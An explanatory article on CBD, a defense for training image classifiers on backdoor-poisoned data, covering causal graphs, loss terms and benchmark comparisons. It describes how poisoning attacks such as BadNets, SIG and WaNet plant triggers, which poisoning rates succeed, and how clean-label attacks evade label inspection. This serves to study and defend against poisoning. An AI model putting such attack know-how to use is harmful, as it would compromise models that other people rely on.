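# Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD): training a clean image classifier on poisoned data

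## What is a backdoor attack, and in what sense is it a confounder?

Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD) is a method for training an image classifier on data that an attacker may have tampered with. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, introduced it at CVPR, one of the main computer-vision conferences. It addresses the backdoor attack, in which someone alters part of the training data so that the finished model works normally until a particular signal appears in an image, and then gives an answer of the attacker's choosing. CBD trains two networks, one meant to soak up the attacker's signal and one meant to avoid it, and keeps only the second. The rationale comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with telling the effect of one thing on another from mere correlation. In the original experiments most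 attacks came close to failing; later tests by other groups have often found much weaker protection. (An unrelated certified detector of backdoors, also from 2023, shares the abbreviation.)

### A poisoned dataset

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its 50,000 training images are split evenly among ten classes, such as ship, frog and dog. Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 training images that do not show dogs, adds a small checkerboard patch to the corner of each, and changes their labels to "dog". A company then trains a network on the data in the usual way. The network learns what dogs look like from the 5,000 real dog images, but it also learns that the patch means "dog", since every training image with the patch has that label. The attack goes unnoticed until the network is given an image of a ship with the patch and classifies it as a dog.

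The patch is the trigger and "dog" is the target label. In an early demonstration, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed limit signs whenever they had a special sticker on them. A trigger can also be a faint second picture blended into the whole image, or a slight warping of the image.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. It is 10 percent in this example, which is also the default in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Attacks can often succeed at much lower rates. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues ran six attacks on CIFAR-10, and four of them succeeded almost every time at a rate of 0.5 percent, or 250 images. The distribution of altered images across classes also matters, so *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible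 Defences* (2021) tracks a second ratio, the share of poisoned images within a single class. In the example, the "dog" class has grown to 10,000 images, and half of them are poisoned.

This is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes labels as well as pixels. Its weakness is that a ship labelled "dog" looks wrong to anyone who checks. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that checking a few hundred images can be enough to expose the attack. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to find the training images whose labels fitted worst. The worst 300 or so included about 20 poisoned images, some of them plainly mislabelled.

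A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged, so a patched dog is still labelled "dog". This kind of attack is harder to carry out. When Turner and colleagues added only the patch to correctly labelled images, the attack mostly failed. Even at 25 percent poisoning, its success rate exceeded 50 percent for only one class. A network that can recognise the animal gains little from learning the patch. They therefore distorted the images first, just enough to make them hard to classify, so that the patch became easier to learn than the image's own features.

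Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, altered a larger share of the target class. They added a faint brightness ramp to 20 to 40 percent of the handwritten digits in one class, or a faint sinusoidal ripple to 20 percent of the images of one traffic sign. On the digits, the attack's success fell quickly when less than 20 percent of the class was altered. The ripple attack, known as SIG, is the clean-label attack in Zhang and colleagues' main tests.

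The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. If the target label is "dog", for example, the ASR on CIFAR-10 is the share of the 9,000 non-dog test images that the model classifies as dogs when the patch is added. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants an ASR near zero without losing much clean accuracy.

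Turner and colleagues leave out images from the target class when they compute ASR, as do Zhang and colleagues. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR over all test images. Under that definition, a flawless model would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10 if the target class were dog, because it would correctly label the 1,000 patched dogs as dogs. Under either definition, a low ASR does not mean that the model classifies patched images correctly, since a patched ship labelled as a frog also counts as a failed attack.

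### What the defender knows

Zhang and colleagues use the setting Li and colleagues described two years earlier. The attacker prepares the poisoned images in advance, adds them to the dataset, and has no further involvement. The defender controls the whole training process but does not know which or how many images are poisoned or what the trigger looks like, and has no separate clean data. The defender's goal is to train a model as good as one trained only on clean images.

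Without clean data, the defender cannot use Turner and colleagues' filter, which needed 1,024 trusted images, or many of the methods for repairing a finished model. The defender also doesn't know how many images are poisoned. The number might be zero, and throwing out suspicious images from an untouched dataset only loses useful examples. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) notes that some attackers control the training procedure or edit a pretrained model directly. CBD does not try to deal with them, which makes the defender's task easier. It best suits an organisation that can afford to train its own models but gets its data from outside.

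### The attack as a common cause

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate beyond any effect of one on the other. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of ice cream sales and shark attacks, which rise together because summer increases both, even though neither causes the other.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a backdoor attack plays the part of summer. Their causal graph has three variables: the image X, the label Y, and the attack B, which equals 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. They draw it from general knowledge of how such attacks work, since methods that infer a causal graph from data cope badly with anything as high-dimensional as images. It has three arrows:

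- X → Y: what the picture shows determines its label.
- B → X: the attacker adds the trigger to the picture.
- B → Y: the attacker changes the label to the target.

Two paths now connect the image X and the label Y. One is the direct arrow X → Y, which a classifier should learn. The other is X ← B → Y, along which the image has no influence on the label. The patch and the label are correlated along this path only because the same attacker supplied both. Ordinary training learns correlations from both paths without distinguishing between them, and the correlation it learns from the second path is the backdoor.

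The word "backdoor" has two unrelated meanings here. In Judea Pearl's causal inference, a "back-door path" is any path from X to Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X, as *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (2023) defines it. An example is the path from ice cream through summer to sharks. "Backdoor adjustment" is a statistical correction for such paths. Neither term refers to attackers or security, but in this graph the backdoor attack happens to open a back-door path.

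The correction works by asking a different question. P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given that one comes across the image X. P(Y|do(X)) is its probability if someone sets the image to X by intervention, whatever the attacker was up to. When B is the only confounder, the second can be computed from

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_B P(Y|X,B) P(B).

The ordinary probability P(Y|X) is a similar sum, Σ_B P(Y|X,B) P(B|X), with weights P(B|X) instead of P(B). *Causal Distillation for Alleviating Performance Heterogeneity in Recommender Systems* (2024) likens replacing P(B|X) with P(B) to a randomised experiment, in which the choice of X no longer changes the probability of the confounder.

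Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a picture of a turtle that a backdoored network takes for a dog. CIFAR-10 has no turtles, so suppose that they replace one of its ten classes. Take a turtle with the patch. If it is poisoned (B = 1), its label is certainly "dog". If it is clean (B = 0), an honest labeller has looked past the patch and written "turtle", so the chance of "dog" is 0. In the poisoned dataset only the attacker adds patches, which means that a patched image is poisoned with certainty, and ordinary training arrives at

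P(dog|X) = 1×1 + 0×0 = 1.

The adjustment weights the same two cases by how common poisoning is in the dataset as a whole:

P(dog|do(X)) = 0.1×1 + 0.9×0 = 0.1.

The other 0.9 goes to "turtle", so the classifier labels the picture correctly. *Mind Control through Causal Inference* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the bias to a factor, P(X|B)/P(X), that appears only in the ordinary estimate and not in the adjusted one. For the patched turtle, this factor is 10 when B = 1, because the picture is ten times as common among poisoned images as in the whole dataset, and 0 when B = 0. Multiplying the weights 0.1 and 0.9 by these factors gives 1 and 0, the weights used in ordinary training.

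CBD does not use the formula, and the reason is simple: B is not observed. To weight poisoned and clean cases separately one has to know which are which, and a defender who knew that could just delete the poisoned images. Zhang and colleagues try instead to separate the two influences inside the networks' internal representations. (The later method of Hu and colleagues does use the adjustment, with a stand-in for B that it computes from each image.)

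Pearl also proposed a correction for unobserved confounders, the front-door adjustment, which uses an observed intermediate variable that carries the effect of X to Y. In their conference abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe CBD as using this adjustment, but the preprint contains no front-door formula, and the phrase appears there only as a label in a diagram. It seems safer to read the causal analysis as the motivation for the method than as a derivation of it.

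### How well the graph fits

The graph has further difficulties, though these are inferred from the definitions, not from reported experiments.

Even if B were known, the formula would still need the probability of "dog" for a patched turtle that is clean. The worked example set this second term to 0 by imagining an honest labeller. It can't be estimated from dirty-label data, because no triggered image there keeps its true label. The data therefore violate a condition statisticians call positivity, which requires every image to have some chance of turning up both with and without the attack. Hu and colleagues list positivity among the assumptions of their adjustment theorem, and explain that violating it means conditioning on an event of probability zero, as the formula does here. A model can still extrapolate from turtles without patches, but it then has to treat the patch as irrelevant,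 and nothing in the formula justifies that.

The adjusted probability also depends on the fraction of images the attacker poisoned. With 60 percent of the images poisoned, the same sum gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, and a perfectly adjusted classifier would still label the patched turtle a dog. This matters less at realistic poisoning rates, but a defender wants the label the image would have had without an attack, and P(Y|do(X)) is not quite that.

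Clean-label attacks raise a more basic problem. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) requires a confounder to be a cause of the outcome. In SIG the attacker changes no labels, so B does not cause Y. If anything, Y influences B, since the attacker uses the labels to choose which images to alter. But adding an arrow from Y to B creates a loop with B → X and X → Y, which the graphs behind the adjustment formula do not allow. One could remove the loop by splitting X into the original picture, which determines the label, and the altered picture, on which the network trains. The attack then lies on the path from the label to the altered picture and is no longer a common cause of the two. The ripple still correlates with the target class, and a network can still learn it, so a defense that targets this correlation might work anyway, but the original graph would not explain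 why.

Even for dirty-label attacks, where the three arrows do fit, the graph shows that a spurious path exists but not which features belong to it. X is a single node that contains both the turtle's shell and the patch in the corner. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack, so every defense has to assume something. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels, and the resulting model was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A tennis ball also works as a trigger for ImageNet's "tennis ball" class, though nobody tampered with those pictures. To decide which features are spurious, CBD relies on a separate assumption about which features a network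 learns first.

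## How does CBD train a clean network beside a backdoored one?

Zhang and colleagues assume that a network fits poisoned images before it fits clean ones, so they first train a network, f_B, on the poisoned data in the ordinary way but stop after 3, 5 or 8 epochs (passes through the training set). By then f_B should have learned the trigger and not much else. They freeze f_B and train a second network, f_C, on the same data for 100 epochs, with a loss function that discourages f_C from using the features f_B uses. They then discard f_B and use only f_C to classify new images.

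### The early-learning assumption

Zhang and colleagues state the assumption in their conference slides as "Backdoors are easier to learn." Most of the evidence for it comes from Li and colleagues, who poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the training loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to an image's label. A ten-class network that guesses at random has a loss of about 2.30, and one that gives the label a probability of 99 percent has a loss of 0.01.

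For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs. It was almost zero after two epochs for all but SIG and two attacks that work on a network's internal features. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments, where f_B's loss on poisoned images was nearly zero after 5 epochs but f_B was still far from fitting the clean images.

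The patch should be easy to learn because it looks the same in all 5,000 poisoned images and always appears with the label "dog", whereas real dogs vary a great deal. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or needs many more poisoned images.

Shortcuts that nobody planted behave in a similar way, but only when they are easier to learn than the real task. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the digit in 99 percent of the training images. A network trained on them to name the digit was right only 50 percent of the time when colour no longer predicted the digit, against 96 percent for a network trained on data without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour, the same correlation did no harm. So f_B will isolate a trigger only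 if the trigger is easier to learn than the classes are.

Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, consider the assumption typically valid for strong attacks but unreliable for weak ones, such as those with small triggers or few poisoned images. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) still bases its defense on it.

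Even where the assumption holds, f_B is not a pure trigger detector. Li and colleagues plot average losses, and they point out that some poisoned images can keep a high loss. f_B also learns something about ships and dogs from seeing 45,000 clean images five times.

### The ideal objective

CBD compares the two networks through the vectors in their next-to-last layers, R for f_B and Z for f_C. Each has 64 entries. Ideally, f_C would minimise

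L_C = βI(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) + I(Z;R),

where I stands for mutual information, X is the image and Y its label. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells about another, here in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and it is zero when the two are independent.

Minimising −I(Z;Y) makes Z informative about the label. Minimising βI(Z;X) makes Z discard other information from the image, with β setting the weight of this term. Together they form the information bottleneck, an older method for learning compact representations. Zhang and colleagues add I(Z;R), which they call the de-confounder penalty, to make Z independent of what f_B has learned.

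The bottleneck alone would not keep the trigger out of Z. Y is the label in the poisoned dataset, so the patch helps predict it, and minimizing −I(Z;Y) pushes information about the patch into Z. The βI(Z;X) term does little to prevent this, because whether an image has a patch is a single yes-or-no fact and takes up very little information. CBD therefore relies on I(Z;R) to resist the trigger, along with a set of weights that does not appear in the ideal objective.

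Zhang and colleagues can't optimise this objective directly, so they replace each of its three parts with something they can compute.

### βI(Z;X) becomes a penalty on length

Computing I(Z;X) requires the overall distribution of Z, which is unknown. A standard trick is to put a simple distribution in its place, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, which gives an upper bound on I(Z;X). Suppose that f_C maps an image x to a small Gaussian cloud instead of a point, with centre μ(x) and standard deviation σ_d along dimension d. The bound is then the average over images of

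½||μ(x)||² + ½Σ_d(σ_d² − log σ_d² − 1).

Zhang and colleagues set every σ_d to zero, which shrinks the distribution of z to the point μ(x). They keep only the squared length ||μ(x)||² from the bound, as an l2 penalty. But the bound also contains −log σ_d², which goes to infinity as σ_d goes to zero, so the full bound becomes infinite and no longer limits anything.

A better bound would not help, because the problem is I(Z;X) itself. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) proves that the mutual information between two continuous variables is infinite when one is a deterministic function of the other. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) extend this result to almost every choice of weights in deterministic networks with several common activation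 functions, though not the plain ReLU. In the remaining cases they consider, the bottleneck objective is piecewise constant, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

The l2 penalty can still be derived from the formula if σ_d is fixed at 1 or any other positive number. The second half of the formula is then constant, and the gradient is that of the squared length, exactly as in CBD. But a fixed positive σ_d means there is noise, and a shorter vector carries less information because the noise obscures more of it. CBD has no noise, so f_C can halve every vector and double the weights of its last layer without changing its predictions. This part of CBD therefore seems best understood as ordinary regularisation.

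### −I(Z;Y) becomes a weighted cross-entropy

Replacing the I(Z;Y) term with cross-entropy is better justified. I(Z;Y) equals H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. The dataset fixes H(Y), so making I(Z;Y) large means making H(Y|Z) small, and the ordinary cross-entropy loss is an upper bound on H(Y|Z). With only the terms described so far, f_C would be a normal classifier and would learn the backdoor.

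Zhang and colleagues then multiply each image's loss by a weight,

w(x) = CE(f_B(x), y) / (CE(f_B(x), y) + CE(f_C(x), y)),

where CE is the cross-entropy of each network on that image. Images that f_B already fits get a weight near 0, and images that f_B finds hard get a larger one. Some invented but plausible losses show how this works:

| Image | Loss of f_B | Loss of f_C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
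| Poisoned, f_C untrained | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.004 |
| Clean, f_C untrained | 1.50 | 2.30 | 0.39 |
| Clean, f_C has learned it | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Poisoned, f_C has learned the trigger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Poisoned, f_B missed the trigger | 1.50 | 2.30 | 0.39 |

At the start of training, a clean image has about 90 times the weight of a poisoned one. The 5,000 poisoned images make up 10 percent of the dataset but only about 0.1 percent of the total weight, which is close to deleting them.

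If f_C fits a poisoned image, the weight rises to 0.5, but this has little effect because f_C's loss on that image is then close to zero. The weight times f_C's loss always stays below f_B's loss on the same image, here 0.01. A more serious limitation is that the weight is never negative. It can weaken the pull towards the trigger but not reverse it, so it does not make f_C unlearn a trigger it has already picked up. Li and colleagues' method does push f_C away from the trigger, by raising the loss on suspected images.

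If f_B doesn't learn the trigger, the weighting gives no protection, so the poisoned image in the last row has the same weight as a clean one. It could even have more, because a ship labelled "dog" is a hard example for a network that has learned a little about ships and nothing about patches. If f_B's loss on that image were 3.00, the image's weight would be 0.57.

Clean images that f_B learns quickly also start with low weights, about 0.04 if f_B's loss is 0.10, so f_C initially learns less from the easiest examples of each class.

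The formula is identical to the earlier "relative difficulty score" of Nam and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues cite that work for the observation that networks prefer easy correlations, but not where they introduce the weights. In Nam and colleagues' main tests, 95 to 99.5 percent of the training images fit the shortcut, and the weights increase the influence of the few that contradict it. In a poisoned dataset, by contrast, the images that fit the shortcut are usually the minority, and the weights reduce their influence on training.

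The methods also differ in how they train the biased network. Nam and colleagues train both networks at the same time, smooth the losses with a moving average, and give the biased network a modified loss that gives more weight to images it already gets right. On the coloured digits, the full method raised accuracy from 50 to 74 percent, but accuracy stayed at 50 when the biased network used ordinary cross-entropy. They say this is because ordinary cross-entropy also trains the biased network on part of the real task.

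CBD trains f_B with ordinary cross-entropy and relies on early stopping instead. This may well have the same effect, since the shortcut dominates most at the beginning of training, but Nam and colleagues' experiment did not include early stopping, so it can't show whether it does. The experiment does show how important it is to keep f_B from learning the real task.

### I(Z;R) becomes a contest with a discriminator

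Mutual information compares pairs (z, r) in which z and r come from the same image with pairs in which they come from unrelated images. If the two kinds of pair have the same distribution, z and r are independent, and knowing r tells us nothing about z.

CBD produces the second kind by shuffling the vectors within a training batch. A small additional network, the discriminator D, takes a pair and outputs a score. Zhang and colleagues train D to give true pairs higher scores than shuffled ones, and train f_C to close the gap:

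L_adv = min over f_C, max over D, of E_true[D(z,r)] − E_shuffled[D(z,r)],

where E is the average over pairs of the given kind. Suppose that both r and z record whether the image has a patch. In true pairs the two records always agree, and in shuffled pairs they often don't. D can learn to score agreement highly, and f_C can then reduce L_adv by dropping the patch from z.

The objective follows the Wasserstein GAN, an image-generation method, and a technique that limits how steeply D's score can change. Under such a limit, the largest gap that any D could achieve is the Wasserstein dependency measure, described in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019). Like mutual information, it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues maximise it to make representations richer, whereas CBD minimises it.

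A good reason to prefer an alternative to mutual information is that large values of it are practically impossible to certify from data. Ozair and colleagues show that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples.

Mutual information stays the same if every z shrinks by half, but the Wasserstein measure depends on distances between vectors. It goes to zero as the z vectors shrink towards a point, even if they still encode the patch perfectly. f_C can therefore lower L_adv by making its vectors shorter, which the l2 penalty already encourages. A small discriminator may also fail to detect some kinds of dependence. So although L_adv penalises dependence between Z and R, a low value does not establish that I(Z;R) is low.

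### Independence conflicts with accuracy

Even if I(Z;R) could be estimated perfectly, training could not reduce it to zero if Z and R both identified the class of every image, as Z should in a good classifier. Z and R would then share at least the information in the class, which is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats on balanced CIFAR-10.

After five epochs f_B is a mediocre classifier, so the minimum possible I(Z;R) is lower but still above zero. If the correct class can be predicted from R for 60 percent of images, Fano's inequality implies that I(Z;R) is at least 0.75 nats for a perfectly accurate f_C. Z and R can be fully independent only if R contains no information about the real classes or f_C loses some accuracy.

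Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that f_B may still capture some causal relations, and that encouraging independence may remove predictive information from f_C. They respond that CBD reduces the confounding as far as possible while preserving the causal relations, and they rely on their experiments to support this claim.

One of those experiments used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot r and z before and after training a CIFAR-10 network under the BadNets patch attack. After training, the two sets of points were clearly separated. This is weak evidence of independence, since adding a constant to every vector in R would also give a separate cloud, one still completely dependent on the first. The other plots are more informative because they show that the poisoned images form their own clusters in r but lie close to images of their true class in z.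 For this attack, f_C seems to have ignored the patch, whether or not Z and R were close to independent.

### Putting the pieces together

The loss that f_C actually minimises is

L_C = L_wce + L_adv + β||μ(x)||²,

where L_wce is the weighted cross-entropy. Each round of training updates the discriminator, recomputes the weights from the current losses of both networks, and then updates f_C. L_adv has no coefficient of its own, so β is the only adjustable number in the formula. The other important setting is the number of epochs for f_B. With too few, f_B may miss the trigger. With too many, it learns the real classes, the weights of clean images fall, and L_adv starts to penalise features that f_C needs.

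Zhang and colleagues try 3, 5 and 8 epochs and β values of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. They choose among them by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training set, measuring accuracy on the remaining fifth, and rotating which fifth is held out. This fits the assumption that the defender has no clean data, but the held-out fifth is poisoned too.

That favours backdoored networks, at least for dirty-label attacks. Suppose 10 percent of the held-out data is poisoned and two candidates each classify 90 percent of clean images correctly. A candidate with a fully working backdoor labels every patched ship a dog, which agrees with the poisoned labels, so it scores 0.9×0.9 + 0.1×1 = 91 percent. A candidate with no backdoor recognises the ships, which counts as an error against the poisoned labels, so it scores 81 percent. The selection rule would therefore pick the backdoored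 network. This does no harm if all nine combinations of settings prevent the backdoor, but if some fail, the rule will tend to pick one of the failures.

It is hard to say how sensitive CBD is to the length of f_B's training. A different group, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), varied it from 1 to 9 epochs in *Secure Transfer Learning*, though in a setting for which CBD was not designed. They took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained only its last few layers on poisoned photographs of traffic signs. Against a patch trigger, training f_B for one epoch gave a clean accuracy of 75 percent and an ASR of 94 percent, while nine epochs gave 61 and 77 percent. With no defense, the figures were 79 and 96 percent. They read the joint fall in accuracy and ASR as a sign that clean and trigger features were entangled in the representation. The network learned poisoned and clean images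 at a similar pace in this setting, so the result illustrates what happens when the early-learning assumption fails. It gives little guidance on how many epochs to use when the assumption holds.

### The missing ablation

An ablation removes one component of a method at a time to measure how much each contributes. Zhang and colleagues report no ablation for CBD in the paper or its appendix, so readers can't tell from their results how much of the protection comes from the weights and how much from the independence penalty.

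The weights have the same form as those in a method for biased datasets that used no causal graph, and by the numbers above they nearly remove the poisoned images from training on their own. L_adv is the part meant to separate the attacker's influence from the picture's. If an f_C trained with the weights but without L_adv resisted attacks just as well, the causal argument would have inspired CBD but contributed little to its performance.

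## What did the original experiments show against other defenses?

There is no ablation, so the evidence for CBD is how well the complete method works. Zhang and colleagues tested it against six attacks and compared it with five other defenses. CBD had the lowest average attack success rate on all three datasets, between 0.9 and 1.8 percent, and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Later tests by other groups have only partly reproduced these 2023 results.

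### The attacks

The datasets are CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a subset of ImageNet. GTSRB has 39,252 small training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and the ImageNet subset has 12,406 larger photographs in 12 classes. Zhang and colleagues used WideResNet-16-1, a small convolutional network, for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and the larger ResNet-34 for the ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues had used the same datasets and networks. The six attacks work as follows:

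- BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, adds a small patch.
- Trojan also adds a patch, but computes it from a trained network. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, adjusted its pixels until they strongly activated chosen neurons.
- Blend mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, reached an ASR above 90 percent by adding about 50 poisoned images to some 600,000 photographs of faces.
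- SIG is the clean-label ripple attack from Barni and colleagues.
- Dynamic generates a different trigger for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained the generator so that one image's trigger does not work on another.
- WaNet warps the image slightly. When Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, asked people to tell warped images from untouched ones, they were wrong 28 percent of the time, against 8 percent or less for four other attacks.

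SIG's default poisoning rate of 10 percent is presumably a share of the target class. An average class makes up 8.3 percent of the ImageNet subset, so a clean-label attack could not normally poison 10 percent of the whole dataset.

The Trojan, Dynamic and WaNet attacks were originally designed for an attacker who retrains a finished network or controls its training from the start. In CBD's setting, the attacker can only supply data. This could matter for WaNet, because Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained in the standard way on warped images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp itself, and added a special training mode to prevent this.

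### The rival defenses

Fine-pruning, Mode Connectivity Repair (MCR) and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) repair a finished network, and all three need some clean data.

Fine-pruning relies on the observation that triggers often activate neurons that stay dormant on ordinary images. In *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), the defender runs clean images through the network, removes the least active neurons from its last convolutional layer until accuracy starts to drop, and then retrains the remaining network on clean data.

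MCR, from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, looks for a better network between two existing ones. Let w₁ be the weights of the backdoored network and w₂ those of a copy fine-tuned on clean data. The defender draws a curve between them,

φ(t) = (1−t)²w₁ + 2t(1−t)θ + t²w₂,

and uses clean data to choose the bend θ so that the networks all along the curve classify well. Networks a short way along it often keep their accuracy but lose the backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 test, which joined two backdoored networks using 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.1 had 88 percent accuracy and an ASR of 1.1 percent.

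Neural Attention Distillation (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) starts by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored network, called the teacher, on a small clean dataset, which was 5 percent of the training data in the original tests. The defender then fine-tunes the original network on the same images, with a penalty for differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. An attention map adds up a layer's squared activations at each position, so it shows which parts of the image the layer responds to. The aim is to stop the network responding to the trigger.

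Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and decoupled training (DBD), like CBD, need no clean data.

ABL, the method of Li and colleagues, also relies on the early-learning assumption. For the first 20 epochs, it trains in reverse on any image whose loss falls below 0.5. This keeps the loss on most clean images from falling much further, but the network learns poisoned images so quickly that their loss drops well below 0.5 anyway. ABL then isolates the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, it trains normally on the other 99 percent while raising the loss on the isolated images. On CIFAR-10, the isolated 1 percent is 500 images, so at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images stay in the normal training data. The method can still work because all the poisoned images link the trigger to the same target label, and unlearning that link on a few hundred images can be enough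 to break it.

DBD, from Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, does not rely on the early-learning assumption. It has three stages:

1. Train all but the final layers without labels. The network never sees that a patched ship has the label "dog", so it places the picture near other ships.
2. Freeze those layers and train the final ones with all the labels. Patched ships labelled "dog" now tend to have a high loss, because they look like ships to the network.
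3. Keep the labels of the images with the lowest loss, half of them in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and fine-tune the whole network, treating the rest as unlabelled.

### The main comparison

The ASR and accuracy figures below are averages over the six attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the extra computing time under BadNets, compared with training without a defense.

| Defense | Clean data needed | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Extra time (%) |
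|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.65 | 85.14 | – |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 82.03 | 81.38 | 32 |
| MCR | Yes | 19.39 | 77.52 | 199 |
| NAD | Yes | 14.20 | 80.67 | 13 |
| ABL | No | 10.25 | 84.62 | 20 |
| DBD | No | 4.53 | 86.43 | 358 |
| CBD | No | 1.60 | 87.00 | 14 |

(For MCR, Zhang and colleagues print 127 percent, but their timings of 3,445 and 1,152 seconds give 199.)

CBD also came first on the other datasets. It averaged an ASR of 1.82 percent and an accuracy of 95.17 percent on GTSRB, and an ASR of 0.91 percent and an accuracy of 87.90 percent on the ImageNet subset. DBD came second on both, with ASRs of 3.42 and 2.36 percent. The ImageNet averages exclude Dynamic and WaNet because Zhang and colleagues omitted attacks they could not reproduce on that dataset.

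CBD also had a negligible effect on accuracy when the CIFAR-10 training data was not poisoned. It reached 88.95 percent, compared with 89.14 percent for ordinary training.

Under attack, CBD was more accurate than the undefended network, by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10. Part of this gain may come from data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and masking training images). Zhang and colleagues used augmentation for every defense but do not mention it for the undefended networks. Li and colleagues, who used a similar set-up, left it out of the attacks because it can weaken backdoors. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, comparing the defenses with the undefended networks overstates what the defenses themselves achieve. The comparison among the defenses would still be fair in this respect.

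Fine-pruning did surprisingly badly, given that its inventors had used it to eliminate some backdoors completely. *Neural Attention Distillation*, which reported similar failures, suggests that the last convolutional layer of WideResNet-16-1 has too few neurons, so the same neurons respond to both clean images and the trigger. But Fine-pruning also left an ASR of 92.95 percent with the much larger ResNet-34 on the ImageNet subset, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

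### How much do small differences mean?

The tables don't report variation across random seeds, so they don't show how much the figures would change if the same networks were retrained. Comparing results from different papers gives a rough idea. For NAD against Blend on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-16-1, *Neural Attention Distillation* reports an ASR of 4.04 percent, Li and colleagues report 4.56 percent, and Zhang and colleagues report 10.65 percent. Differences in set-up may account for some of this variation, but a gap of a few points against a single attack is weak evidence that one defense is better than another.

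CBD's lead over DBD is more consistent than that. Its ASR was lower in 15 of the 16 combinations of attack and dataset, which would be surprising if the two methods were equally good and only chance separated them. The settings might still favour CBD. Zhang and colleagues searched over nine combinations for CBD, while for the rivals they mostly used the settings in the original papers. (They did tune NAD on GTSRB and the ImageNet subset.)

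### Where CBD did worst

On CIFAR-10, WaNet was the hardest attack for CBD to defend against, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.24 percent. On GTSRB, WaNet's ASR is 3.13 percent in the results table but 3.41 percent in the text, and the printed average is more consistent with 3.41.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that f_B has more trouble capturing WaNet's trigger because it is stealthier than a patch. This seems to confuse being hard for people to notice with being hard for a network to detect. Nguyen and Tran chose warping because people are bad at noticing it and networks are good at it. In Zhang and colleagues' loss curves for ordinary training, the loss on WaNet's poisoned images falls almost to zero within several epochs, as it does for BadNets, Trojan and Blend. The curves show only averages, but they give no sign that WaNet is especially hard to learn.

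On GTSRB, CBD's ASR against SIG was 5.41 percent, slightly worse than those of NAD (5.35), ABL (5.09) and DBD (4.70). ABL also did better against SIG on the ImageNet subset, with an ASR of 0.22 percent compared with CBD's 0.45. Zhang and colleagues guess that the reason is similar to the one for WaNet, since SIG blends its trigger into the background and changes no labels. They call this a limitation of CBD. The explanation is more plausible for SIG than for WaNet, because SIG was one of the attacks that networks learned more slowly in Li and colleagues' experiments.

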